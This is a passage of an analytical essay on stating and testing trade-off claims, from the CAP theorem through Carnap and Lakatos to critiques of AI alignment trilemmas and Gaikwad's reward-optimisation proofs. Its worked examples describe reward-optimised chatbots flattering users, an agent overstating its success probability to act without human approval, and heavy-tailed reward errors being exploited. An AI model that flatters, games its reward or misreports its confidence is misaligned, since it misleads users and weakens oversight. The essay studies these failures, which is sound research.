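Brewer's slogan was too vague to prove, and the theorem that replaced it was hard for designers to apply. Both problems took years to sort out. Anyone who claims a similar conflict between properties of other systems, such as AI systems, can check for them in advance.

### Nine tests for a trade-off claim

The history of CAP suggests nine tests:

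1. The claim names a class of systems. The CAP theorem covers every algorithm for a register.
2. The setting is separate from the properties. "Pick two" listed partition tolerance as a property, although it is an assumption about the network, and engineers then argued about what a "CA" database was.
3. The claim specifies who chooses what. In CAP, the designer chooses an algorithm, and an adversary then chooses the requests and which messages the network loses. If the algorithm could also choose which nodes fail, it could count as available by crashing them all.
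4. Someone with a complete record of a run can check whether each property holds, or measure how far it holds. This is possible for linearizability, but not for Fox and Brewer's undefined requirement that a system "survive" partitions.
5. Trivial solutions don't count. A register that always returns 0 is available, but it is no evidence that availability is compatible with a useful kind of consistency.
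6. Any two of the properties are compatible. Gilbert and Lynch gave an algorithm for each pair.
7. The conclusion survives small changes to the definitions. The bound on combined read and write times holds for both linearizability and sequential consistency, whereas Theorem 1 fails if every partition eventually ends.
8. The exact terms are close enough to the words they replace. Spanner is "unavailable" in the theorem's sense, yet Google's own teams treat it as highly available.
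9. The claim specifies what would refute it. One linearizable register that responds to every request, even if the network loses every message, would refute Theorem 1. Nothing comparable would refute a slogan whose terms are matters of degree.

Whether a claim is true can depend on whether errors are random or chosen by an adversary. Suppose Oslo sends ten copies of each message over a network that loses one copy in ten. If the losses are random and independent, all ten copies disappear about once in ten billion messages. An adversary who chooses the losses can remove all ten every time. Similarly, a claim about biased human feedback has to specify whether it concerns the biases raters actually have or the worst biases the definitions allow.

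### Definitions for proof, refutation and design

Someone might state a trade-off in order to prove it, to let others try to refute it, or to help engineers design systems. The best definition of a term can differ between these goals. For example, here are three ways to define a responsive database:

| Goal | Definition of "responsive" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that no database is good enough | Every request eventually gets a response | The proof also covers every stricter definition |
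| Refute a claim about a running database | Every request gets a response within half a second | One late response is enough |
| Choose between designs | The share of requests that get a response within half a second | Engineers can compare designs and their costs |

Lynch notes that papers with both an algorithm and an impossibility proof often define the "same" problem twice. They use a demanding definition for the algorithm and a lenient one for the proof, which makes each result as strong as possible. But a definition can be too lenient, as in Theorem 1, which lacked a deadline.

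Unlike a claim about one product, an impossibility theorem can be refuted just by describing a system and proving that it has all the properties, even if nobody would ever build it. Lynch calls such systems *counterexample algorithms* and complains that people unfairly criticise them for being impractical.

A valid theorem can also be of little practical use. *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, a forum post, proposes a $10 million prize for a proof that nobody can guarantee the alignment of ever more intelligent AI systems. Such a proof is meant to persuade governments to regulate AI. One commenter on the post imagines a chief executive replying that the proof's assumptions don't apply to his company's system.

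Another commenter compares the proposed theorem to the halting theorem, which states that no program can determine whether every program will eventually stop. Programmers can still prove that many particular programs stop. Similarly, a developer needs only one aligned system, not a test that works on all systems. To rule this out, a theorem would have to establish the much stronger claim that no sufficiently capable system can be proved aligned. Even then, the developer might accept being 99.9% certain that a system is aligned.

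### Carnap on exact concepts

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* gives his four criteria for a good replacement:

- **Exactness.** The new concept has clear rules of use.
- **Similarity.** It preserves the uses of the old concept that matter for the purpose.
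- **Fruitfulness.** It helps people to state general laws or to connect the subject with established theories.
- **Simplicity.** It is the simplest concept that meets the other criteria.

All four are matters of degree, and similarity allows large changes. People once counted whales as fish, but biologists stopped because a concept of fish that excludes whales was more useful to them.

Before looking for a formal definition to replace an informal term, people should use examples to clarify which sense of the term they mean. Gilbert and Lynch's definition of availability is exact and simple, and theorists have proved a lot with it. Whether it is close enough to the everyday concept depends on the intended use, since it suits a phone calendar better than a large data centre.

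A single word may need several precise definitions. Carnap distinguished two senses in which evidence can confirm a hypothesis. Evidence *absolutely* confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis's probability is then above some threshold, say 90%. It *incrementally* confirms a hypothesis if it raises that probability. Evidence that raises the probability from 1% to 10% confirms the hypothesis only incrementally. Evidence that lowers it from 99% to 98% still confirms the hypothesis absolutely.

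The philosopher Carl Hempel showed that some plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap's explanation was that some of the principles are about absolute confirmation and others are about incremental confirmation.

A trilemma can go wrong if a term changes meaning partway through the argument. For example, someone might use Gilbert and Lynch's definition of availability to prove that a database must sometimes be unavailable, and then conclude that its customers should expect outages. This doesn't follow, because the proof is about an isolated node that doesn't respond, while the conclusion is about the share of requests that fail.

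Carnap also observed that scientific concepts often develop from yes-or-no categories into comparisons and then into numbers, as when "warm" leads to "warmer" and then to a temperature. Researchers working on CAP made a similar move when they began to measure latency in milliseconds instead of asking whether a system was available.

### How researchers arrive at a proof

Carnap's criteria help people judge a definition but not find one. In Lynch's experience, researchers usually develop the definitions and the proof together, and their first attempts are often wrong.

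Lynch reports that her guesses about whether a task is possible have been wrong about half the time. She therefore recommends alternating between looking for an algorithm and trying to prove that none exists, because the reason one algorithm fails may apply to all of them, and a failed proof may suggest an algorithm. She and her colleagues once tried to prove that n programs sharing one resource fairly need a shared variable with at least n values. The variable seemed to need enough values for every program to record its presence. While studying why their proofs failed, they found a fair algorithm that needs only about n/2 values.

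The first statement of a problem is often too strong or too weak. Suppose a system must eventually give a resource to every program that asks for it. This is trivially impossible, because one program could take the resource and never return it. The requirement should apply only if programs return what they take. If a statement is too weak, a trivial algorithm may satisfy it.

Once researchers have a proof, they can often make the theorem more general. After Lynch, Michael Fischer and Michael Paterson proved their 1985 result about agreement between machines, they noticed that the proof required only that the machines could reach either of two decisions, so the theorem also covered protocols for deciding whether to complete a database transaction. They also found that the result still holds even if a machine can send a message to all the others in a single step.

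Some assumptions are essential. Lynch, Yishay Mansour and Alan Fekete studied protocols that deliver messages reliably over a channel that may lose packets. They proved that a fixed set of packet labels is not enough if there is a limit on how many packets each message needs in the best case. They were trying to remove this condition, which looked like a technicality, when other researchers found an algorithm that uses a fixed set of labels but needs more and more packets for each new message. The algorithm is useless in practice, but it shows that the theorem is false without the condition.

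Small changes to a definition can also change the number in a result without changing the general conclusion. When n programs share a resource, fairness might mean limiting how often others can overtake a waiting program. The variable then needs at least n + 1 values, or 101 for a hundred programs. If fairness means only that no program waits forever, about 50 values are enough for a hundred programs. The required number still grows at least in proportion to the square root of n, so under both definitions more programs eventually need a larger variable.

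Lynch expects most engineers to keep working on a task after someone proves it impossible, perhaps by accepting a solution that works with high probability. We should therefore check whether a theorem still holds when a high probability of success is enough. The 1985 result does not hold if the machines can toss coins, because an algorithm by Michael Ben-Or then ensures that they never disagree and that they reach a decision with probability one. The result for three machines, one of which may send false messages, is more robust. They cannot be certain of agreeing, and Karlin and Yao showed that randomised algorithms can succeed with a probability of at most two thirds.

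### How counterexamples change definitions

*Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) presents the history of a theorem in geometry as a classroom dialogue. According to the theorem, a polyhedron (a solid with flat faces) with V corners, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The teacher presents a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Cauchy imagines that the surface is made of rubber, cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat. With one face removed, he has to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. He draws diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. He then removes the triangles one at a time from the outside, in an order that keeps the total the same. The last triangle has three corners, three edges and one face, which gives 1.

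A student called Alpha objects that a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another student, Delta, replies that this is not a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a single surface and the hollow cube has two. Alpha then joins two triangular pyramids along an edge, which gives 3. Delta adds a rule that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. A picture frame satisfies this rule but gives 0, so Delta adds another rule to exclude it.

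Alpha sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. R. Baltzer, a nineteenth-century mathematician, seriously suggested much the same thing. Lakatos calls Delta's method *monster-barring*. It can protect any claim from any counterexample, but the claim may end up true only by definition.

A better response is to make the first step of the proof a condition of the theorem, instead of inventing a rule for each exception. The hollow cube and the picture frame both fail at this step, because neither surface can be stretched flat after losing one face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out that such conditions can also exclude solids that satisfy the formula. For example, a theorem that excludes every solid with a tunnel also excludes a cube with a square hole drilled through it, even though it satisfies the formula (16 −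 24 + 10 = 2). A more general theorem would relate V, E and F for all polyhedra.

When a counterexample contradicts a proof's conclusion but none of its stated steps, the proof must depend on an unstated assumption. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist (2009)* quotes Lakatos's term for the faulty step, the "guilty lemma", and notes that it may have been hidden until the counterexample appeared.

Kleppmann's criticism of Theorem 1 follows this pattern. His counterexample is a register that waits until the partition ends before answering, and the unstated assumption is that some partitions never end. Stating the assumption repairs the theorem. Replying only that a register that takes three days to answer isn't "really" available would be monster-barring. Adding a deadline to the definition would be legitimate, as long as it applied to every system and someone checked that the proof still worked.

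### The risk of defining a concept too early

Lakatos's history also suggests an objection to formal definitions. Concepts usually become precise only through long debate, so an early definition may capture the wrong concept. Students may then learn the definition without knowing which problems it was meant to solve. Lakatos complains that some textbooks present a cumbersome definition of polyhedra without mentioning the counterexamples that led to it.

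The philosopher Peter Strawson made a related objection to Carnap. He argued that to replace an ordinary concept with an exact one is to "change the subject" and leave the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise only because ordinary language is vague, and disappear when people use more precise language.

That reply doesn't work for availability. A shopkeeper can sensibly ask how often customers will see an error message, and Theorem 1 doesn't answer that question. Strawson's objection is a good one against anyone who cites the theorem as an answer.

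Exact definitions are still worth making, because they are easier to correct than vague ones. Kleppmann could show precisely where Gilbert and Lynch's definition differs from what engineers measure, which would have been much harder with Brewer's slogan. Carnap also allows for correction, since he accepts that several replacements for a concept can coexist and that later ones can improve on earlier ones. Lynch adds that when many people are proving results in an area, they discuss their assumptions carefully, which helps them settle on good ones. She doubts that a field with algorithms but no impossibility results would develop equally precise problem statements.

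The greater danger is keeping the old word for the new concept. Kleppmann avoided this by calling algorithms whose operations always finish "terminating", which few people would take as a guarantee of uptime.

### What a proof checker can settle

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, unless the checker has a fault. In the work on CAP, a checker would not have accepted the step that Gilbert and Lynch treated as obvious in their proof about t-connected consistency. It would also have rejected any proof of Kleppmann's claim that "opportunistic terminating linearizability" is impossible, because the central-node algorithm has that property.

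A proof checker can't determine whether the definitions express what their author meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. If someone writes Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, using natural numbers, the left side for a cube is 8 − 12 + 6 = 0 + 6 = 6. The formal statement is false for the cube, although the formula is correct in ordinary arithmetic. Writing it as V + F = E + 2 avoids the problem.

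Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous, because the checker accepts the proof. If we define a polyhedron as anything with V − E + F = 2, Euler's formula has a valid one-line proof. If the assumptions contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, including any trilemma. Lynch and her colleagues faced a similar risk when they proved results about clocks. They thought nobody would read a full description of the machines, so they listed only the properties they needed. She warns that such a theorem might apply to no systems, and advises authors to check that some interesting system satisfies the assumptions.

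Authors can use a proof assistant to check their definitions as well as to prove the main theorem. For example, they can prove that a cube counts as a polyhedron. For a trilemma, they can prove that at least one system fits the assumptions, that each pair of properties is compatible, and that a system which does nothing doesn't qualify. Each check rules out a particular mistake, but all of them together can't show that a definition is the intended one.

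People have to check a formal definition against the cases they care about. A commenter on *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* argues that even if someone proved that a program can or cannot be "formally aligned", we still wouldn't know whether a formally aligned program might do something that kills everyone.

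## Alignment trilemmas stated in words

Writers usually argue for alignment trilemmas in prose, with terms too loose for a proof. A related but more exact claim often exists, and comparing the two shows what the prose left undefined.

### Generality, agency and alignment

The online "pick two" essay on generality, agency and alignment bases its argument on existing designs. Its examples include chatbots, AlphaGo and self-driving cars. Self-driving cars can be aligned agents because they only drive, so their designers can write detailed safety rules. The essay has no example of an aligned general agent because nobody yet knows how to build one.

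We would find no examples of such systems whether they were impossible or the problem was merely unsolved. The essay's concession that the trilemma may be surmountable fits the second explanation.

A more serious problem is that "agency" is used in two senses. For general systems, it means choosing and pursuing open-ended goals, yet AlphaGo counts as highly agentic even though its designers chose its only goal. If agency requires choosing goals, AlphaGo has almost no agency and is no longer an example of an aligned agent. If agency only requires acting without step-by-step instructions, coding agents built on general language models have it too, and how well aligned they are is an open question.

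The second meaning can be tested. Researchers could have one language model first answer questions, then run commands with a person's approval, then run them without approval. At each stage they would measure the share of its actions that its user objects to, rather than the total number, because an agent that does more has more chances to go wrong. They would repeat this with narrow systems. If the trilemma holds, the share should rise as systems get more freedom, and rise more for general systems than for narrow ones.

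*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a trilemma with related but exactly defined terms. No AI system can be *accurate* and *trusted* and also have *human-level reasoning*. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if some group of people assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

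The proof uses the task of deciding whether a program halts on every input. For any system S, we can write a program G whose input is another program, P, and a supposed record of S examining P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, G runs P on the same input and returns something different from P's output. Otherwise, G halts at once. People who trust S can prove that G always halts, because G runs P only when S has concluded that P always halts. But S can never give that verdict on G, because someone could then feed G its own code together with the record, and G would have to return something different from what it returns.

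People can solve this problem only because they assume that S is accurate. Without that assumption, their proof fails, and so does the theorem. The theorem doesn't involve agency, so it doesn't settle the essay's conjecture. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions, which might be good enough in practice, could be compatible with each other.

### Autonomy, reliability and creativity

The terms in *The CAP Theorem for AI Agents*, which calls its trilemma ARC, are more definite. An agent is autonomous if no person or external mechanism checks its work. It is reliable if its chance of ever failing doesn't approach certainty, however many tasks it does. It is creative if it can handle an open-ended range of tasks that nobody could list in advance. (LessWrong rejected the post automatically under a rule against text written or edited with language models.)

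According to the post, an agent without a checker can avoid errors only by sticking to cases someone specified beforehand, which makes it a "glorified script". A creative agent therefore needs something to catch its errors, and whatever catches them counts as oversight.

The post's fixed chance of error on every task makes two of the three pairs impossible, because it applies to scripts too, and a creative agent under supervision would also fail eventually. Suppose the agent makes an error once in 1,000 tasks and its reviewer misses one error in 100. An error then gets through about once in 100,000 tasks, and the chance of at least one in a million tasks is 99.995%. The post concedes that reviewers are fallible but argues that a human has context that a second model lacks. That context may reduce the rate, but not to zero.

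Exempting scripts from the assumption would make autonomy and reliability compatible, but the post would then have to show that no creative agent deserves the same exemption.

The terms also overlap. A program could search for mathematical proofs and output only those its built-in checker accepts. Such a program can attempt problems nobody has thought of, no person reviews its work, and it never outputs an invalid proof unless the checker is faulty. If the checker counts as external, the program isn't autonomous, and autonomy by definition rules out most ways of being reliable. If the checker counts as part of the program, the program is a counterexample, as long as giving up on a problem doesn't count as failure.

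A small theorem underlies ARC. Let ε_n be the chance that the agent fails on task n if it has not failed before. Its chance of never failing is the product of the terms (1 − ε_n). If every ε_n is below 1, this product is above zero exactly when the sum of the ε_n is finite. With a fixed positive ε, the sum is infinite, so the agent is certain to fail eventually. But if ε_n is 0.01/n², the agent has a 1% chance of failing on its first task and a 0.01% chance on its tenth, and the chance that it ever fails is below 1.7%. If ε_n is 0.01/n, the error rate also falls towards zero, but too slowly for the sum to be finite, so the agent is again certain to fail eventually.

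ARC requires both that every task carries some risk and that open-ended tasks keep an agent's error rate from falling fast enough. Only data can establish the second claim.

The available data mostly concern progress within a single task. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's *hazard*, its chance of failing in the next moment if it hasn't failed yet, stays constant. If so, an agent that completes half of the tasks that take a human one hour would complete a quarter of those that take two hours, and 80% of those that take about 19 minutes. Zhao reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that Ord has since concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

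Zhao shows that success rates at different task lengths can't establish that an agent's risk of failure per minute declines during a task, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so the average risk among the remaining attempts is about 1.5%, although the risk within each task never changed.

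Zhao also ran four preregistered experiments on two open reasoning models. In each, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which both versions of the task shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. A longer task can therefore make each step harder as well as adding steps. These results are discouraging for long tasks, but they don't settle ARC. That would require error rates over long sequences of tasks, for both creative and restricted agents.

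A different conflict involving autonomy does have a proof, given in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026). An agent chooses an action and reports how likely the action is to succeed. It may act without a human only if the reported probability reaches a threshold, say 90%. The agent is helpful if it chooses the best action, calibrated if its report equals the true probability, and autonomous if it always acts without a human.

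Suppose the best action has a 70% chance of success. The agent can report 70% and ask for approval, report 90% and act, or choose a safer but less useful action. Each option preserves only two of the three properties. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, but Lovén and colleagues also work out when the agent benefits from exaggerating. If the agent's penalty is the square of the difference between the reported and true probabilities, reporting 90% instead of 70% incurs a penalty of 0.04. The agent then gains by exaggerating if the reward for acting without approval is above 0.04. A designer can use this calculation to set the rewards or the threshold, whereas ARC offers no comparable number.

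### Correctness, lack of bias and decisiveness

Venugopal gives a formal argument for his trilemma about questions that the facts in a prompt don't settle. It has four premises:

1. The facts leave two answers open, A and B, and don't rank them.
2. A decisive response is either A or B.
3. If the facts don't rank the answers, an unbiased response is neither A nor B.
4. A correct response follows from the facts, and neither A nor B does.

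The first three premises are enough to derive a contradiction from the definition of bias. The derivation does not use correctness or any property of language models.

The third premise is also stricter than Venugopal's own definition of bias, which rules out presenting one answer as uniquely preferable *without stating an additional assumption*. In his scholarship example, a model could respond that, assuming need matters more than grades, the needier student should get the scholarship. This response names a student, states its assumption, and makes a conditional claim that follows from the facts, so it arguably has all three properties under the written definition. Venugopal recommends such responses, but as a way to manage the trilemma by weakening its terms.

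Bias is better defined as a property of the rule a model follows than of a single response. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) does this for rules that rank tied competitors. A rule is *anonymous* if swapping names in the input only swaps them in the output. Suppose two students have identical grades and identical need. Swapping their names leaves the input unchanged, so the ranking must stay the same. But an anonymous rule must also swap their names in the ranking, so it cannot place either student above the other. The rule can leave them tied, or someone can supply outside information, such as a coin toss.

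This theorem doesn't cover the original scholarship question, because those students differ. The rule "Choose the student with greater need" is anonymous and decisive. People may disagree about whether it is a good rule, but a proof about symmetry can't settle that dispute about values. Feys's definition suggests a simple test for language models: swapping the two names and seeing whether the choice follows the name or the record. The tester should also vary which student comes first in the prompt, since order also distinguishes them.

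A closely related result in voting theory is a real trilemma. According to *Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2024), Moulin proved in 1983 that no voting rule can always treat voters alike, treat candidates alike and choose a single winner. If two voters support different candidates, swapping both the voters and the candidates leaves the votes unchanged, but treating candidates alike would require the winner to change. A rule can meet any two of the requirements by declaring a tie, breaking ties alphabetically or always following the same voter. Researchers have since looked for rules that meet all three requirements in every case where any rule could, and Xia proved in 2023 that such rules always exist. A similar aim might suit language models, which could then refuse or choose at random only when there is a real tie.

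### Optimisation, fidelity and generalisation

Ulurmak and Kurban define the three properties on their engineering checklist in terms of evidence. Optimisation effectiveness means that a training method measurably improves its proxy, such as a reward score. Fidelity means that evidence supports using the proxy to measure the intended target for the relevant people and context. Robust generalisation means that the improvement persists under changes, attacks and conditions of use specified beforehand.

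These definitions give little reason to expect a conflict. Fidelity depends partly on the evidence for the proxy, so a team could increase it by running a better validation study, without changing the model. This isn't a trilemma in the usual sense, and the name may mislead people who see only the diagram.

A checklist remains useful even if one method does well on all three counts. Developers use it to report what the method optimised, how anyone checked that the proxy measures the target, and under which changes the result held up. Ulurmak and Kurban also want anyone who claims a failure to specify what would count against the claim. For example, someone who claims that a model has over-optimised its reward should give up the claim if stronger optimisation improves both the reward and an independent measure of the target, across repeated training runs and changed conditions.

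Ulurmak and Kurban treat a suspicious pattern in scores, or disagreement among judges, as only a symptom. Showing that the pattern accompanies repeated selection of models by score establishes an association. They allow causal language only when researchers have changed the optimisation, the proxy or the conditions and observed the effect, or have gone further and explained the mechanism.

Their own audit of ten models stays at the first two levels. Capability scores ranged only from 0.86 to 0.92, while scores for resisting 100 attempts at an attack ranged from 0.15 to 0.52. They don't conclude from this difference that safety varies independently of capability, because they found a directly reported 100-attempt score for only two of the ten models, and the underlying tests differed.

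The checklist doesn't support any predictions. A developer can't use it to show that a perfect method doesn't exist, or to predict which property will suffer if training becomes more intense. Ulurmak and Kurban describe, but have not run, an experiment that could support a local prediction. Researchers would vary the amount of reinforcement learning within one model family, keep everything else as constant as possible, and measure both the proxy and the target. The checklist could also fail if teams that use it catch no more problems than teams that don't.

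### Theorems, data and checklists

Venugopal's trilemma is the best candidate for a theorem. Feys has in effect proved that deciding conflicts with treating people alike when their cases are identical. A theorem covering cases that differ would first need a definition of bias that doesn't simply forbid an answer.

The two trilemmas about agents are empirical claims. Testing whether generality, agency and alignment conflict requires comparing the same model with different amounts of freedom. Testing ARC requires long records of errors, and the theorem about ε_n would then show whether failure is certain if the trend continues. Until those data exist, ARC is more useful as a checklist, since engineers don't need an impossibility proof to choose between restricting an agent's tasks, paying for oversight and accepting some failures.

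Ulurmak and Kurban's version is already a checklist, and it works better as a checklist than as a claim about what is possible. Whether there is a theorem about the same three properties is a separate question that depends on Gaikwad's formal definitions.

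## A trilemma about human feedback and its two formal versions

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tried twice to turn the conflict between optimisation, fidelity and generalisation into a theorem. The 4 September 2025 version derives the trilemma from a formula for how training changes a system. The 15 September version is about how many human judgements a system needs to learn what people value when some judgements are biased. Gaikwad had posted no later version by December 2025.

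Nobody seems to have published a check of the proofs. The closest thing to a reply is from Ulurmak and Kurban, who cite the first version as an influence but note that stronger optimisation can also improve the target. Apart from two earlier results about flawed rewards, the checks and worked examples below are therefore original. They show that the trilemma is false as the first version states it, and that the second version's bound doesn't support the claim in its abstract. A small change to the second version gives a true and stronger result.

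### The alignment gap

In the first version, every response has a utility, U, which is its true value to people, and a proxy reward, r, both between 0 and 1. The *alignment gap*, Δ, is the average of r − U over a system's responses, so a positive gap means that the proxy overrates those responses on average.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a weak business plan is sound, and it has two possible responses:

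| Response | Utility | Proxy reward | r − U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Flattering | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

If the two are equally likely before training, the gap is 0.3 and average utility is 0.6. Training then multiplies each probability by exp(βr) and rescales. Gaikwad calls the result the *tilted policy* (a policy is a system's rule for choosing responses). At β = 5 the chatbot flatters 73% of the time, the gap is 0.53, and average utility falls to 0.42. At β = 20 it flatters 98% of the time, the gap is 0.78, and average utility falls to 0.21.

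Here the gap rises as people become worse off, but it can also rise when they benefit. Suppose one response has a proxy reward of 1 and a utility of 0.8, while the other has 0.2 for both. Strong optimisation raises the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 and average utility from 0.5 to 0.8.

The size of the gap also depends on an arbitrary choice. Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, so subtracting 0.8 from both proxy rewards in the table changes no predicted comparison and no tilted policy. The rewards become 0 for honesty and 0.2 for flattery, and the values of r − U become −1 and 0. As β grows, the chatbot flatters almost every time and its gap approaches zero, which is supposed to be the ideal.

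### The covariance identity

The main lemma of the first version is correct. Let f be any quantity that varies from response to response. As β increases, the average of f changes at a rate equal to the covariance of f and the training score:

d/dβ E[f] = Cov(f, r)

The covariance is positive if responses with high scores also tend to have high f. The identity follows from the quotient rule. The average of f under the tilted policy is the sum of p·exp(βr)·f divided by the sum of p·exp(βr), where p is each response's original probability. Its derivative with respect to β is E[f·r] − E[f]·E[r], the covariance of f and r.

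With f = r − U, the identity gives the rate at which the gap changes. For the chatbot, the covariance at β = 0 is 0.05, so the gap initially rises at a rate of 0.05 per unit of β. With f = U, the identity gives the rate at which utility changes, which is −0.04 for the chatbot. This second use is more valuable because it shows that a little more optimisation helps people if better responses tend to get higher scores, even if the scores are wrong in other ways.

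The covariance depends on β. By β = 20, the chatbot gives nearly the same response every time, so the rate at which the gap rises has fallen from 0.05 to under 0.004.

### The proof of the trilemma

Gaikwad defines the three properties as follows:

- **Strong optimisation (O):** a stable tilted policy exists for every β, however large.
- **Faithful value capture (V):** the highest gap over all values of β is zero, in the conditions where people will use the system.
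- **Robust generalisation (G):** the gap stays within a stated tolerance across a whole family of conditions that differ from training.

Theorem 6 states that no method can guarantee all three if the feedback is finite and noisy and the proxy is sometimes wrong.

Two of these definitions already have problems. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the formula for the tilted policy works for every β, so O always holds and no designer can choose to give it up. The chatbot with the shifted scores satisfies V even though it ends up flattering everyone.

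The proof relies on a lower bound for the gap:

Δ(β) ≥ Δ(0) + kβ − cβ² − cσ/√m − cW

k is positive if, in the original system, responses with higher scores also tend to be more overrated. σ is the noise in the human judgements, m is the number of judgements, and W is how far the conditions of use differ from those of training. Each c is some positive constant.

Gaikwad derives this bound only for β below some limit, because the derivation approximates a curve by its initial slope. In the proof of Theorem 6, Gaikwad then lets β grow without limit and says that the linear term, kβ, dominates, but the negative term in β² grows faster. Suppose k is 0.05, the constant in front of β² is 0.01, and the gap starts at 0.3, with no noise and no change of conditions. The bound is highest at β = 2.5, where it guarantees a gap of at least 0.36. At β = 20 it guarantees only a gap of at least −2.7, which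 every system satisfies because no gap can be below −1.

An appendix states the bound without the β² term. Its proof assumes that the covariance is always at least a fixed multiple of the scores' variance, but uses the original system's variance throughout. Using the original variance is reasonable only for small β, because the variance shrinks as the system settles on one response.

The terms for noise and changed conditions don't help either, because both are negative. The last term makes the bound weaker as W grows, so the bound allows a smaller gap after a large change of conditions than after a small one. Gaikwad nevertheless interprets this term as showing that a change of conditions makes the gap worse. The appendix also argues that generalisation fails because the term has no limit, but a lower bound that falls towards minus infinity doesn't rule anything out.

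The first version also states in several places that the gap tends to infinity. This contradicts its assumption that utility and proxy reward lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the gap between −1 and 1. One of these claims is a separate theorem, which states that the gap grows without limit if the covariance always stays above some positive number. But the gap can rise by at most 2, so a covariance of 0.01 or more could last only until β reached 200. The theorem is therefore true but applies to no system. Lynch warned that this can happen when authors list assumptions without checking that something satisfies them.

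### An error that optimisation corrects

A bad proof can have a true conclusion, so it is worth looking for a counterexample. Gaikwad's general claim is that if the proxy is imperfect, optimisation must widen the gap. Consider two responses that are equally likely at first:

| Response | Utility | Proxy reward | r − U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The proxy is wrong about response B, and the gap at β = 0 is −0.15. At β = 5, the system gives response A 98% of the time and the gap is about −0.005. As β grows further, the gap approaches zero and average utility approaches 1, up from 0.75. The proxy's mistake matters less as β grows because the system gives B less often.

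A move from −0.15 to 0 is an increase, as the covariance identity predicts, and Gaikwad could point this out in reply. But the move is towards perfect agreement between the proxy and the target.

This example also refutes Theorem 6. O holds as always. V holds because the highest gap over all values of β is zero. For G, suppose every prompt has two responses like these, and users ask the prompts in different proportions than in training. The gap never exceeds zero in any mixture of the prompts, so it stays within any tolerance. Noise in the judgements changes the outcome only if it lifts B's score above A's, which can't happen if it moves each score by less than 0.4. A system trained on finite, noisy feedback with an imperfect proxy can therefore have all three properties.

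The covariance identity does lead to a correct, narrower statement. If there are finitely many responses and one has the highest score, the system settles on that response as β grows. The final utility is the utility of that response, and errors about the others stop mattering. Optimisation therefore does harm in the first example, where the top-scoring response is flattery, and good in the second, where it is the best response available. A developer who plans to optimise hard should check the highest-scoring responses rather than the proxy's average accuracy.

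When scores have no upper limit, the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the sum of the true utility and an error. They show that penalising a system for departing from its original behaviour, which developers do to limit the damage from errors, can fail if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose some response has a score of a million because of an error. A system that gives it once in a thousand times gains a thousand points on average, while 99.9% of its behaviour stays the same. The penalty for this change is tiny, and people gain nothing from the higher score.

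If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty enough makes average utility as high as one likes. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails, though they think errors in real reward models are probably not independent of utility. A bounded reward, such as the one Gaikwad assumes, prevents the catastrophic case but not ordinary harm like the chatbot's flattery. So assuming only that the proxy is sometimes wrong isn't enough to determine whether optimisation helps or hurts.

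### Five methods for under $250

The first version also reports experiments with five training methods, using GPT-4.1 and a model that Gaikwad calls GPT-4-mini. The methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, supervised fine-tuning (imitating good answers) and direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Gaikwad tested each method at five levels of pressure, using three random seeds.

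The gap rose with pressure for every method, by 0.03 per unit of β for supervised fine-tuning, 0.05 for direct preference optimisation and 0.09 for reinforcement learning. Under strong pressure, models agreed with false prompts such as "2+2=5" more than 80% of the time. When Gaikwad reworded the test prompts, the gap was 0.18 higher than on prompts like those in training. A stricter limit on how far reinforcement learning could move the model reduced the rise by 18%, but proxy scores also fell by 10%.

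These results may well be right for these models, since flattery and similar faults are common, but they are much weaker as a test of the trilemma. Gaikwad reports that no method had all three properties and that only direct preference optimisation fully had two, O and V. But V requires that the gap never exceed zero, and the estimated gap for this method starts at 0.06 and rises. The experiments must therefore use a looser sense of V than the theorem does.

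The rates are also hard to compare because β is a penalty weight in one method, the number of training steps in another and a temperature in a third. Gaikwad measured utility with high-quality human labels, which could share some of the biases of the ordinary ones. The whole project cost less than $250, or at most about $3 for each of its 75 training runs. Even with perfect measurements, five methods falling short would be only an observed trade-off, and a sixth method could avoid it.

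### Two worlds and a biased rater

The second version is closer to an indistinguishability argument, and its bound doesn't involve β at all.

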